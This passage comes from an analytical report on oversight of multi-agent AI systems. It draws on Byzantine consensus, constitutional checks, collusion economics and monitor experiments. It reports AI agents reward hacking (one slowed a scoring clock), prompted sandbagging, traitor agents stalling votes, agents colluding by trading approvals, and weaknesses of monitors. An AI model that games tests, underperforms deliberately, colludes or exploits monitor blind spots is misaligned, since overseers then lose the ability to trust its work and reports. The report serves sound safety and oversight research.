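These protocols assume that at most *f* members are faulty, but they cannot check this. If more than *f* are faulty, the guarantee no longer holds.

They also assume that every member knows who sent each message. If an agent could launch ten helpers and get each a vote, it could raise the number of traitors at will. So somebody has to decide which agents are members and issue their signing keys. In a company this will probably be a central office, so even a group that votes without a leader depends on a central authority for its list of voters.

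Finally, honest members must follow the procedure correctly. Castro and Liskov also require that all members start in the same state and always produce the same result from the same input. Two honest copies of a file server meet the second requirement, but two honest language-model reviewers often don't, because they may disagree about the same change.

Such disagreement can easily stop a quorum from forming. Suppose that seven honest reviewers and three traitors vote on a harmful change, and that each honest reviewer independently misses 30 per cent of harms, as in the earlier examples. The traitors vote to pass it. Blocking the change takes seven votes, so all seven honest reviewers have to notice the harm, which happens 8 per cent of the time. Passing it also takes seven votes, so at least four honest reviewers have to miss the harm, which happens 13 per cent of the time. In the other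 79 per cent of cases neither side has a quorum, and the outcome depends on what the company does by default. If it blocks by default, the traitors can hold up harmless work by voting against it. If each honest reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about 30 per cent of harmless changes would be blocked.

The generals' original method avoids this deadlock. Each general sends his opinion to the others through the protocol, so all the loyal generals hold the same list of opinions and apply the same rule to it. A company could likewise use the protocol only to make sure that every agent has the same ten verdicts, including the traitors'. The agents could then apply any counting rule, such as blocking a change after a single flag, and all honest agents would get the same outcome. This takes about 180 messages per verdict and removes the need for a trusted counter, but the reviewers still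 miss as many harms as they would with a trusted counter.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that if a faulty sensor supplies meaningless readings, their method ensures only that all the processors use the same reading. The refund agent's summary, "removed redundant lookup", is a faulty input of this kind. Ten honest reviewers who see only this summary could follow the protocol and unanimously approve a change that lets the company pay refunds twice.

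The generals also want to avoid a bad plan, but Lamport and colleagues don't define "bad" because they find it hard to formalise. They argue that a few traitors can change a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option could be called bad. This is reasonable when the vote is about which of two plans looks better, but much less reassuring when the question has a right answer. If four honest reviewers see that a change causes double payments and three don't, the vote is close, but passing the change is still a mistake, and three traitors would be enough to pass it.

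The protocol also does not keep data confidential. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty member may leak whatever it processes, so every reviewer who can read the payment records is another possible source of a leak.

### Copies of one model

The limit of *f* faults is useful only if faults are unlikely to occur together. Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently. To make this plausible under attack, they recommend that each machine run different code and a different operating system, with its own password and administrator. They also mention N-version programming, in which programmers separately write versions of the same program, though Knight and Leveson's earlier experiment had found that such versions often fail together.

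A Byzantine fault-tolerant group of ten agents can tolerate at most three faults. That limit doesn't protect ten copies of one language model, because a shared blind spot or a single persuasive message can make all ten fail together.

A group of 3*f* + 1 agents that tolerates *f* faults can survive the complete failure of any one model only if no model supplies more than *f* members. Three models could then supply at most 3*f* members, one too few, so the group needs at least four different models whatever its size. A group of ten could use three copies of one model, three of another and two each of the remaining two. A group of 100, which tolerates 33 faults, could use 25 copies each of four models. If two of the four models share a weakness, an attacker could exploit it to make both fail together, and the group would no longer be safe. This is a real possibility, because different models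 often make the same mistakes.

### Agents that negotiate an agreement

Language-model agents can also try to reach agreement by talking to each other. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on any one of these numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The run counted as a success if all the honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

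Even without traitors, the agents succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs with groups of 4, 8 and 16. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of 4 to 33.3 per cent in groups of 16. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that there might be traitors, when there were none, reduced their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

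Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four traitors to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each combination 25 times. Success collapsed with just one traitor. The traitors rarely got the group to accept a wrong number; the group usually ran out of time instead. The voting rule made this easier as traitors were added, because ending the run took stop votes from six of the eight honest agents when there was one traitor, but from all eight when there were four.

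The traitors were also weaker than real Byzantine ones, because they had to send everyone the same message. Both models are small, though, and the best current models would probably do better. Still, the task needs no intelligence. When there are no traitors, the rule "everyone takes the lowest number proposed in the first round" always works and takes only a few lines of code. The experiment is a good reason not to let agents negotiate something that a fixed rule can settle.

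The default outcome of an oversight review matters because a traitor can prolong the discussion until time runs out. The traitor can get a harmful change through if a timeout counts as approval, or stop all work if it counts as refusal.

### A panel without a leader

A leader that proposes an answer has more power than one that only puts requests in order. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that members may vote for any proposal that beats their own. A mediocre answer can then reach a quorum with votes from members whose own answers were worse, even if another member has a much better one. Bad leaders also cause longer delays than in a file system, because each new attempt requires more slow calls to language models.

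DecentLLMs has no leader. Worker agents answer a question in parallel, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange scores and combine them with the geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the evaluators' scores is smallest. An extreme score shifts this median much less than it would shift an average. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score. It relies on signed messages and a known limit on delays, and it assumes that a majority of each group, rather than two thirds, is honest.

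In simulations, the exchange among evaluators took about 221 seconds regardless of how many were dishonest, while the time for two leader-based designs rose steadily with the number of bad leaders. Jo and Park assumed the worst case, in which all the bad leaders come first. On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs gave 71 right answers, compared with 64 for a leader who needs two thirds of the votes and 50 for one who needs a simple majority. The two leader-based scores are also pessimistic, because Jo and Park assumed that the leader always proposed roughly the worst answer that could still win the vote, and an average leader would do better.

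The test of resistance to dishonest evaluators used a single question. Eight honest evaluators, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, faced up to seven dishonest ones that gave a bad answer full marks and the others zero. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators but chose the bad one with seven, even though most evaluators were still honest. The bad answers in these tests were easy to recognise because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. The honest evaluators were less reliable with ordinary mistakes, giving one wrong answer a combined score of 83 out of 100 and one right answer less than 56. A harmful change that looks like careful work would probably score higher with them than an advertisement, so fewer dishonest evaluators would be needed to get it accepted.

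### Six faulty agents out of seven

One published result seems to break the one-third bound. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that their protocol, CP-WBFT, works perfectly when six out of seven agents (85.7 per cent) are Byzantine. The classical bound allows two out of seven.

The six faulty agents, however, were just weaker models. In one version of the test, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the "Byzantine" ones were GPT-3.5-turbo. In the other, the honest agent was Llama 3.1 8B and the rest were Llama 3 8B. Nobody told the weaker models to lie, and they followed the protocol and tried to answer correctly. In the GPT version, 70 per cent of all the agents' answers to the mathematics questions were right before a fully connected group had exchanged anything, so about two thirds of the supposedly faulty agents' answers must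 have been right.

For each test, Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions that the stronger model did well on and the weaker one did badly on. Some were school mathematics problems, and others tested whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, such as how best to choke an opponent in judo.

Under CP-WBFT, each agent attaches a confidence score to its answer and adopts a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher score. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In the Llama version, the score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Zheng and colleagues had trained it on answers labelled right or wrong. Only one agent in seven was right at the start, but in a fully connected group all seven ended up with the right answer to every question. The probe had given the stronger model's answers higher scores,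 so the other agents copied them.

Zheng and colleagues counted the group as successful if its chosen answer was right, even if the agents disagreed. In a network where all messages passed through a weak agent at the centre, only two of the seven agents finished with the right answer on average, but the group's recorded accuracy was still 100 per cent.

None of this contradicts the one-third bound, which concerns whether honest members can always agree with each other, whatever the traitors do. With six traitors among seven members, the one honest member has nobody to agree with, and Lamport and colleagues set such cases aside as vacuous. CP-WBFT addresses a different problem, finding the one good answer among several sincere ones. A reliable indicator of correctness is enough to solve that problem, however many of the agents are weak. The probe is such an indicator, but it needs access to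 every model's internals, so in practice a trusted party has to run it, and that party would be doing much of a supervisor's work.

Without the probe, CP-WBFT did much worse on the safety questions. When the GPT agents stated their own confidence, the fully connected group got three of the ten right.

### Confidence that an agent reports about itself

A more serious weakness of self-reported confidence is that a dishonest agent can claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* by adding agents that gave a weak model's answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. In a fully connected group, every other agent receives such an agent's answer, and under CP-WBFT, those whose own confidence is below 1.0 adopt it.

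Lee and colleagues propose a protocol in which agents ignore how confident other agents say they are. Instead, each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers. It discards up to *F* of the answers it scored below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. *F* is the number of unreliable neighbours the designers want to allow for, which was three in these tests. The network must also have enough connections that no part of it becomes isolated when every agent ignores *F* neighbours.

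The table shows how often the strong honest agents were right before and after six rounds of exchange in fully connected groups of seven. In the first three tests, each group also had two weak but honest agents.

| Questions | Strong honest model | Dishonest agents | CP-WBFT | Scoring by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
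| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics contest | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

CP-WBFT failed with one lying agent in seven, although the classical bound tolerates two. This criticism clearly applies to confidence that agents state in words, which is the only kind available for closed models such as GPT-5. It would be harder for an agent to fake its confidence if a trusted party measured it with a probe.

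The new protocol protects strong agents well, but in all four of these tests they were slightly less accurate after discussion than before it. In the clearest case, the contest with GPT-5.6-sol, all four honest agents solved every problem on their own, so a simple majority vote of the seven agents would have been right every time. After six rounds of discussion, the honest agents were right 93 per cent of the time. The discussion also took 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a vote. The protocol helped more in groups with weak agents, whose accuracy on the first set of mathematics problems rose from 26 to 34 per cent.

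This result again doesn't contradict the one-third bound, even though three of the seven agents were dishonest, because the dishonest agents behaved in only one way and the test measured whether answers were correct. Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven and nine agents, on questions that take a single reply and no tools. They also acknowledge that the method depends on how well each agent can judge an answer. An overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong, however many honest neighbours it has.

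## Divided authority in formal models and human institutions

The protocols for Byzantine faults divide one power, the vote, among members who all do the same job, while constitutions also divide power by giving different jobs to different bodies. James Madison made the best-known defence of that arrangement in a series of newspaper essays in 1788, which he wrote to persuade New Yorkers to accept the draft US Constitution. Critics had objected that the draft mixed legislative, executive and judicial powers that should be kept separate.

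In *The Federalist 47*, Madison accepts the principle behind the objection. He calls the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands, whether of one person, a few or many, "the very definition of tyranny". A body that both makes and enforces the laws can write an oppressive law in order to enforce it oppressively. Having many members doesn't prevent this. In *The Federalist 48*, he quotes Thomas Jefferson's complaint about Virginia's legislature, that 173 despots "would surely be as oppressive as one". If a hundred agents wrote the payment company's code, set the rules for approving it and judged their own compliance, the company would have the same problem, however often the agents voted.

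### Separate functions and mutual vetoes

Madison argues that separate departments may have some control over each other. He reads Montesquieu, the French writer whom the critics cited, as objecting only when the same people hold the whole power of two departments. On this reading, a president may veto laws as long as he can't make them alone. Madison also reviews the American state constitutions and finds that none kept the three powers entirely apart.

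Madison then argues that the departments of government need some control over one another. Virginia's constitution declared the powers separate, but it left judges and executive officers dependent on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. The legislature then decided matters that belonged to the courts and directed the executive. In Pennsylvania, an official review in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury and varied judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed. Madison calls such written limits "parchment barriers". In *The Federalist 51*, he proposes giving the members of each department the means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so. He also argues that, as far as possible, no department should control the appointment or pay of another's members.

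Separate functions and vetoes protect against different problems. Separating functions, as Bisconti and colleagues propose for agents, prevents a party from judging its own work by rules it wrote. A separate judge at the payment company can report that deleting the lookup breaks the rules, but it needs a veto to prevent the deletion. A veto is not enough by itself either, because a refund agent that can edit the approval rules can remove the rule it is about to break. File permissions give software an advantage over the American states, because they can prevent an edit that a written rule only forbids.

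Madison also had doubts about an absolute veto, because an executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Reviewers with a veto could fail in the same ways, by approving changes they haven't read or by blocking other agents' honest work.

### Counting the agents who could have prevented a harm

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, by Sarah Mohsen and Pavel Naumov, gives a formal way to count effective vetoes. Its definition of responsibility comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who discussed the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A decision process has peer *k*-oversight if at least *k*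 agents are responsible on every path to harm.

In their main example, six factories stand around three lakes, A, B and C. Each factory must dump one load of pollutant into one of two lakes, and the factories act in order from 1 to 6. Factories 1 and 4 can use lake A or B, factories 2 and 5 can use B or C, and factories 3 and 6 can use A or C. Four factories can therefore use each lake, and its fish die only if all four dump there. Killing the fish in any lake counts as harm.

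If one agent controls all six factories, it can keep the fish alive by sending two loads to each lake. It alone is responsible if the fish die, so the process has 1-oversight, and nobody else can prevent the harm if this agent malfunctions.

Now suppose one agent controls factories 1 and 4, another controls 2 and 5, and a third controls 3 and 6. After the first three factories have acted, no lake has more than two loads, because only two of those factories can reach any given lake. If each lake has one load, the fish are safe, since at most two more loads can arrive at any lake. Otherwise one lake has two loads, and only that lake is in danger. If factories 1 and 2 both used lake B, for example, its fish die only if factories 4 and 5 also use it. Different agents control those two factories, and either can save the fish by using another lake. The same reasoning applies to the other lakes,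 so the process has 2-oversight.

Two agents can also achieve this if one controls factories 1 to 3 and the other controls factories 4 to 6. If the agent that goes first puts one load in each lake, no lake can end up with more than three. The other agent can also keep every lake to at most three loads by putting one in each, because the first three factories can put at most two loads in any lake. Either agent can therefore guarantee the safety of the fish on its own.

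Mohsen and Naumov prove in general that whenever some division of the decisions gives *k*-oversight, a division among just *k* agents does too. The proof assigns every point in the process a number that works like a safety margin, which is 0 at harmful outcomes and at least *k* at the starting point. No single choice lowers the margin by more than one, and every decision has at least one option that doesn't lower it. Agent 1 makes all the decisions at margin 1, agent 2 makes those at margin 2, and so on up to agent *k*. To reach a harmful outcome, the process has to step down through every margin from *k* to 0. At each step, the agent in charge could have chosen an option that didn't lower the margin, so all *k* agents had the power to prevent the harm.

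A process needs (*k* + 1)-oversight to guard against *k* colluders. At least one of the agents who could have prevented any given harm is then honest, and its strategy works whatever the colluders do. Two agents can be enough to withstand one rogue, whereas a Byzantine protocol without signatures needs four, because one honest agent can prevent the harm without the agreement that a Byzantine protocol requires.

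Some processes don't allow this much protection. If three factories stand around the three lakes and two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake, no division of control gives 2-oversight. The theorem comes with an efficient algorithm to check whether a suitable division exists, but it needs a complete map of the process. Six choices between two lakes lead to 64 outcomes, and each further choice doubles the number. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) proves that when a process is described by a compact formula instead of a full map, checking whether somebody is responsible for every harm belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution. A company could analyse its approval procedure this way, but probably not everything that a hundred agents might do.

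### Harm from inaction

A veto can prevent a harmful action but can't force a necessary one. Jiang and Naumov give the example of clemency in American states where a prisoner sentenced to death is spared only if both the clemency board and the governor agree. Suppose both oppose clemency, and DNA evidence later proves the prisoner innocent. Neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's life, because the other could still have refused. By Frankfurt's principle, neither is responsible for the death, so the process has a responsibility gap. Having the board decide before the governor, as happens in practice, doesn't remove the gap.

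The payment company faces the same problem if two reviewers must approve every change. When they approve a harmful change, both are responsible, because either could have blocked it. When they block an urgent security fix and thieves exploit the flaw, neither is responsible, because neither could have installed the fix alone. Requiring two approvals gives 2-oversight of harmful changes and no oversight of harmful delays. Letting either reviewer approve a change alone has the opposite effect. Two approvals make sense for large payments that nobody can recover, but an emergency shutdown should need only one.

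A majority vote can leave a responsibility gap even for harmful actions. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three agents who all vote to kill a cat. None of them could have saved it alone, so under Mohsen and Naumov's definition none is responsible, although most people would hold all three responsible. The definition leaves out part of what people mean by responsibility, but it identifies the weakness that lets two colluders control a panel of three.

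### Who answers and who acts

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) treats overlapping responsibility as a defect. It describes responsibility as diffused when more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome, because each may blame the other or leave the other to act. But 2-oversight requires this overlap for every harm.

Naumov and Tao's main example is a bill that Congress passes and the president vetoes. If Congress then fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden him. They prove that this kind of overlap is very hard to avoid when agents act in turn and can see all earlier moves. The only processes without it are those in which one agent eventually gains the power to choose any outcome alone. In such a process with only two agents,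 one of them has that power from the start.

The payment company therefore can't have both a backup against every harmful decision and a single agent with the power to prevent it. It can still hold one manager accountable for the result, because the theorem concerns only who could have acted.

People with the power to prevent a harm might not use it. Madison saw this in Pennsylvania, where a large council held executive power. In *The Federalist 48* he argues that its members risked unauthorised measures more freely than a single executive would have, because they weren't individually responsible and were emboldened by one another's example. Srinivasan and colleagues have since measured diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents.

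Adding a second overseer can prevent more harm even if sharing the job makes each overseer less careful. Suppose that a sole overseer fails to prevent 10 per cent of harms. Two overseers whose failures are independent do better as long as each fails on fewer than about 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. Having a partner would therefore have to roughly triple an overseer's failure rate to cancel the benefit. With three independent overseers, each can fail on up to about 46 per cent. But if overseers stay silent because the others are silent, their failures are correlated, and even a small increase in each one's failure rate can cancel the benefit.

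### Redundancy that reduces safety

After the attacks of September 2001, many people in the United States wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He reasoned that people shirk when they expect others to do the work, that a backup can itself cause a failure, and that people take more risks when they feel protected.

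The builders of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added metal plates as a safety measure. In 1966, one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, which led to a partial meltdown. Guards can also become the threat, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. Suppose that one guard in 1,000 is secretly working for thieves, and that any guard can open the gate alone. The chance that at least one guard is an accomplice is 1 per cent with ten guards and 9.5 per cent with a hundred.

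This is consistent with the result that more overseers protect against more colluders, because the effect of adding a guard depends on what each guard can do alone. An extra guard makes theft harder if opening the gate requires every guard's key, but easier if any one key opens it. A reviewing agent at the payment company should therefore be able to block changes but not edit the live software, since each reviewer with a programmer's access is one more agent that could do harm alone.

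The effect on risk-taking is harder to prevent by limiting access. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of harmful changes, but the coding agents test their work less carefully and produce five times as many, then as many harmful changes get through as before. A company can check whether this is happening by counting the harmful changes agents submit before and after it adds reviewers.

### Supervisors who can be bought

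A supervisor with a veto may stop being honest if the agent it watches can reward it for silence. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analyses this with a three-level model: a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who can see things about the work that the principal can't.

In Tirole's illustration, a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample for faults, while the owner sees only that the parts arrive. Suppose the owner cuts the worker's pay by $100 if the engineer reports faults. If the owner can see every payment between them, a fixed salary is enough to keep the engineer honest, since lying earns nothing. But if the worker can pay the engineer secretly, a $50 bribe to hide faults leaves both better off.

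Paying the engineer a bonus for each report of faults doesn't solve the problem. If the bonus is less than $100, the worker can still outbid it. If it is $100 or more, faults cost the two of them nothing in total, and they can share the money. Tirole concludes that in this extreme case the supervisor is useless, so the owner wouldn't hire one. Supervision can become worthwhile again if the owner can observe something else that depends on quality, such as how many parts customers return, and tie the engineer's pay to it.

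Most hidden rewards take forms other than money. Tirole cites studies of French workplaces in which foremen covered for their workers and had less trouble on the shop floor in return, and he notes that defence contractors give jobs to officials who have dealt with them. No court will enforce such a bargain, so it usually depends on a long relationship. The agent is well placed to enforce it because, unlike the principal, the agent knows what the supervisor saw and can tell whether the supervisor kept quiet.

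Tirole therefore recommends keeping these relationships short, moving supervisors around, using outside auditors and running organisations by impersonal rules. These remedies have drawbacks. Outside consultants are expensive and often have limited access to information. A foreman bound by rules can't excuse a worker's absence even when he knows the reason is good.

Two agents that regularly review each other's work could collude in much the same way, by trading approvals instead of money. Each sees how the other has treated its work and can respond in kind. Assigning reviewers at random and hiding their identities would make such trades much harder.

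A supervisor can also accept a reward for not inspecting. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from lying about what an inspection found. A search for suppressed findings won't catch a supervisor that didn't inspect, because such a supervisor has no findings to suppress. Planting known errors works against both kinds of collusion, because the supervisor fails to report the errors in either case.

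Another defence is to divide the supervisor's job. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999), several self-interested regulators share the tasks and means of monitoring a firm, so each has less discretion to abuse. When the regulators offer corrupt deals that the firm would accept whatever its private characteristics, competition among them makes collusion easier to prevent and improves social welfare. But using a related model in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that two regulators make the allocation of resources less efficient than one does, although they leave the firm less profit from its private information.

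### The Gujarat audit experiment

A large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested some of these remedies together. The state required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this system at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

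Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

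The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. It still supports Madison's view that control over appointment and pay can undermine a formally independent check. Gujarat already had many separate auditors, and the improvement came from putting a central body in charge of hiring, paying and rechecking them.

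### Two pairs of eyes in the laboratory

Banks and public offices often require two people to approve an important decision, a practice known as the four-eyes principle. In the formal model, it gives 2-oversight of harmful approvals. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with a bribery game in which either one official or a pair decided how to respond to a bribe. The pairs behaved more corruptly than the single officials. According to Schikora's analysis of the pairs' messages, arguments about their own profit dominated the discussion and crowded out concern for the people corruption would hurt.

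Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, found something similar in a dice game. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The other saw the report, then rolled a die and reported that number. Both earned money only if the numbers matched, which happens by chance about 17 per cent of the time. The pairs reported a match about 82 per cent of the time, much more often than people who made both rolls and both reports alone.

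In both experiments the two people profited from the same dishonesty, so neither had a selfish reason to stop it. Madison wanted to avoid this situation by giving officials rival interests. Schikora's officials could also talk each other into accepting the bribe. The experiments therefore don't show that a second approval is useless when the reviewers gain nothing from approving and decide separately, which is how a company would probably want to set up the review.

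Rotating staff had better results in the laboratory. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004) compared a bribery game between fixed partners with one in which partners changed every round. When partners changed, bribes were significantly smaller and led to harmful decisions less often. This supports Tirole's argument that corrupt bargains depend on lasting relationships.

### Human premises that agents lack

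Whether such measures would work on AI agents depends partly on why they work on people. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) divide the human measures into five groups and propose an equivalent of each for agents. They did not test the proposals. The table lists some of these equivalents and the main condition each measure seems to depend on.

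| Human measure | Version for AI agents | Main condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion | A lasting identity and something to lose |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report, bounties for informers | Awareness of wrongdoing and fear of punishment |
| Monitoring and auditing | Complete logs, overseer agents, random audits | Evidence that an investigator can interpret |
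| Market design | Sealed decisions, restricted messages, changing partners | Few hidden ways to coordinate |
| Governance | Separate teams for building and overseeing agents, rotation of overseers | Overseers who are really independent |

Leniency programmes show how much the human versions depend on fear of punishment. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. One member of the cartel, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Immunity was valuable to MAN because it expected to be around to pay the fine. An agent has no money or career to protect, and its operator can copy it, reset it or relaunch it under a new name.

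Reputation has the same weakness. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who, after "Model A" is sanctioned, releases a "Model A.1" with slightly different parameters and a clean record. Tying the record to the developer would help, since a company does have money and a reputation to lose. A penalty can also affect an agent directly if it is part of the agent's training. Simulated pricing agents trained this way colluded much less when the penalty was large. Such a penalty changes what the agent learns to do, so it doesn't require the agent to fear future consequences.

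Whistleblowing also requires the informer to know that something is wrong. Agents may fall into a harmful pattern during training without representing it as collusion, in which case they have nothing to report. Bounties could also encourage false reports. A human informer can hand over emails or minutes for investigators to check, while an agent's account of its own conduct may be hard to verify. Even when an audit finds a harmful pattern, it may be unclear which agent, or which part of its training, caused it. In human institutions, investigators can more often trace a decision to a particular person.

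Measures that restrict what agents can see and do seem likely to carry over better, because they don't depend on fear or conscience. A company can hide reviewers' identities, make them vote at the same time, log their messages and replay a case with some information removed, and it can do all this more thoroughly with agents than with employees. These measures can conflict, though. Idowu and colleagues point out that restricting communication to prevent collusion may also make it harder for an agent to report collusion.

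Rotation works among people by ending a relationship between two individuals, but two copies of the same model may treat each other leniently without ever having met. In that case, replacing one copy with another would not help, so the company would have to rotate between different models.

The Gujarat result may apply to AI monitors even if they have no interest in being paid. Suppose the team responsible for the coding agents also chooses the monitor, and replaces any monitor that holds up too much work. After a few replacements, the team will probably have a lenient monitor, even though nobody has offered a bribe and the monitor has no career to protect. The company can avoid this by having someone outside the team choose the monitor and recheck a random sample of its verdicts.

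## Experiments with a single monitor model

A monitor can perform poorly even when nobody has an interest in weakening it. Researchers test a monitor by giving it transcripts of agents that cheated or deliberately underperformed, mixed with transcripts of honest work, and counting how many of each it flags.

### From transcript to flag

Most monitors are ordinary language models with instructions to look for misconduct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. The designer first decides whether the monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). An actions-only monitor at the payment company would see the refund agent open a file, delete the lookup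 and run the tests. The written reasoning might also show that the agent relied on another agent's note calling the lookup redundant, a claim somebody could check.

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes a simple monitor in detail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cuts each transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages in every chunk so that the task is always included. The monitor then returns a score between 0 and 10 with a reason. Splitting the transcript probably makes some misbehaviour harder to detect, because an agent may read a warning in one chunk and ignore it in a later one, and the monitor never gets the two together.

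A monitor flags a transcript when its score passes a threshold. METR estimated that its staff had time to handle false alarms on about 5 per cent of harmless runs during an evaluation. A designer can use human-labelled transcripts to find the threshold that gives this rate and measure the share of misconduct that scores above it. In practice the threshold gives only coarse control, because METR's monitors rarely gave scores between the two extremes. If nearly every transcript gets a 0 or a 10, moving the threshold from 3 to 7 changes almost none of the flags.

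A flag can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of automated checks before the human response, starting with probes of the model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If each layer passes on only what it finds suspicious, this saves money just as having cheap peers screen work for a supervisor does. It also has the same drawback, because a harm that the first layer misses never reaches the later ones.

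### The MALT transcripts

METR was already using monitors in its evaluations when it built the MALT data set, but it had no labelled transcripts to check them against. MALT has 10,919 transcripts, in which 21 models work on 403 software and research tasks. One of the two kinds of misconduct that most interested METR was reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating the measure instead of doing the task. METR found 103 cases in which a model did this without being asked to. In one, a model that was supposed to speed up a training script handed in a link to the existing reference model instead of training a new one.

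The other kind is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR found no severe cases in its existing runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made detection too easy. METR therefore had a second model edit the mentions out, for example by changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task".

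At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging. METR also reports the chance that a monitor scores a random bad run above a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The best results were 96 per cent for reward hacking and 91 per cent for sandbagging. These figures are higher than the catch rates, but they give equal weight to every possible threshold, including ones that would flag far too many harmless runs for anyone to read.

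Hiding the written reasoning from the monitor made little difference to detecting reward hacking, though few of those runs had visible reasoning to hide. It clearly made sandbagging harder to detect. METR's explanation is that a cheat leaves evidence in the code, whereas an agent that deliberately does badly may produce work that looks like an honest failure. Having a model rewrite the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages barely affected the results, so these monitors still worked when the reasoning was hard to read, as long as there was some.

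Some of the missed cheating was easy to spot. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, instead replaced the scoring program's clock with one that ran a thousand times slower. A comment in the code called this a "tiny 'performance trick'". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers. A person searching the code for changes to the clock would have found the replacement in seconds. METR thinks better prompts and stronger monitors would prevent many such misses.

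METR also warns against reading too much into the catch rates. The natural cases are few and not very varied, and the prompted ones are often obvious. Subtle sandbagging may be impossible to detect from one transcript because it can look just like the work of a weaker model.

### The Hall and Thompson audit

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had studied, and three newer auditors, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also added a second data set of risky actions that agents had taken for real users. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking in the METR data and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging.

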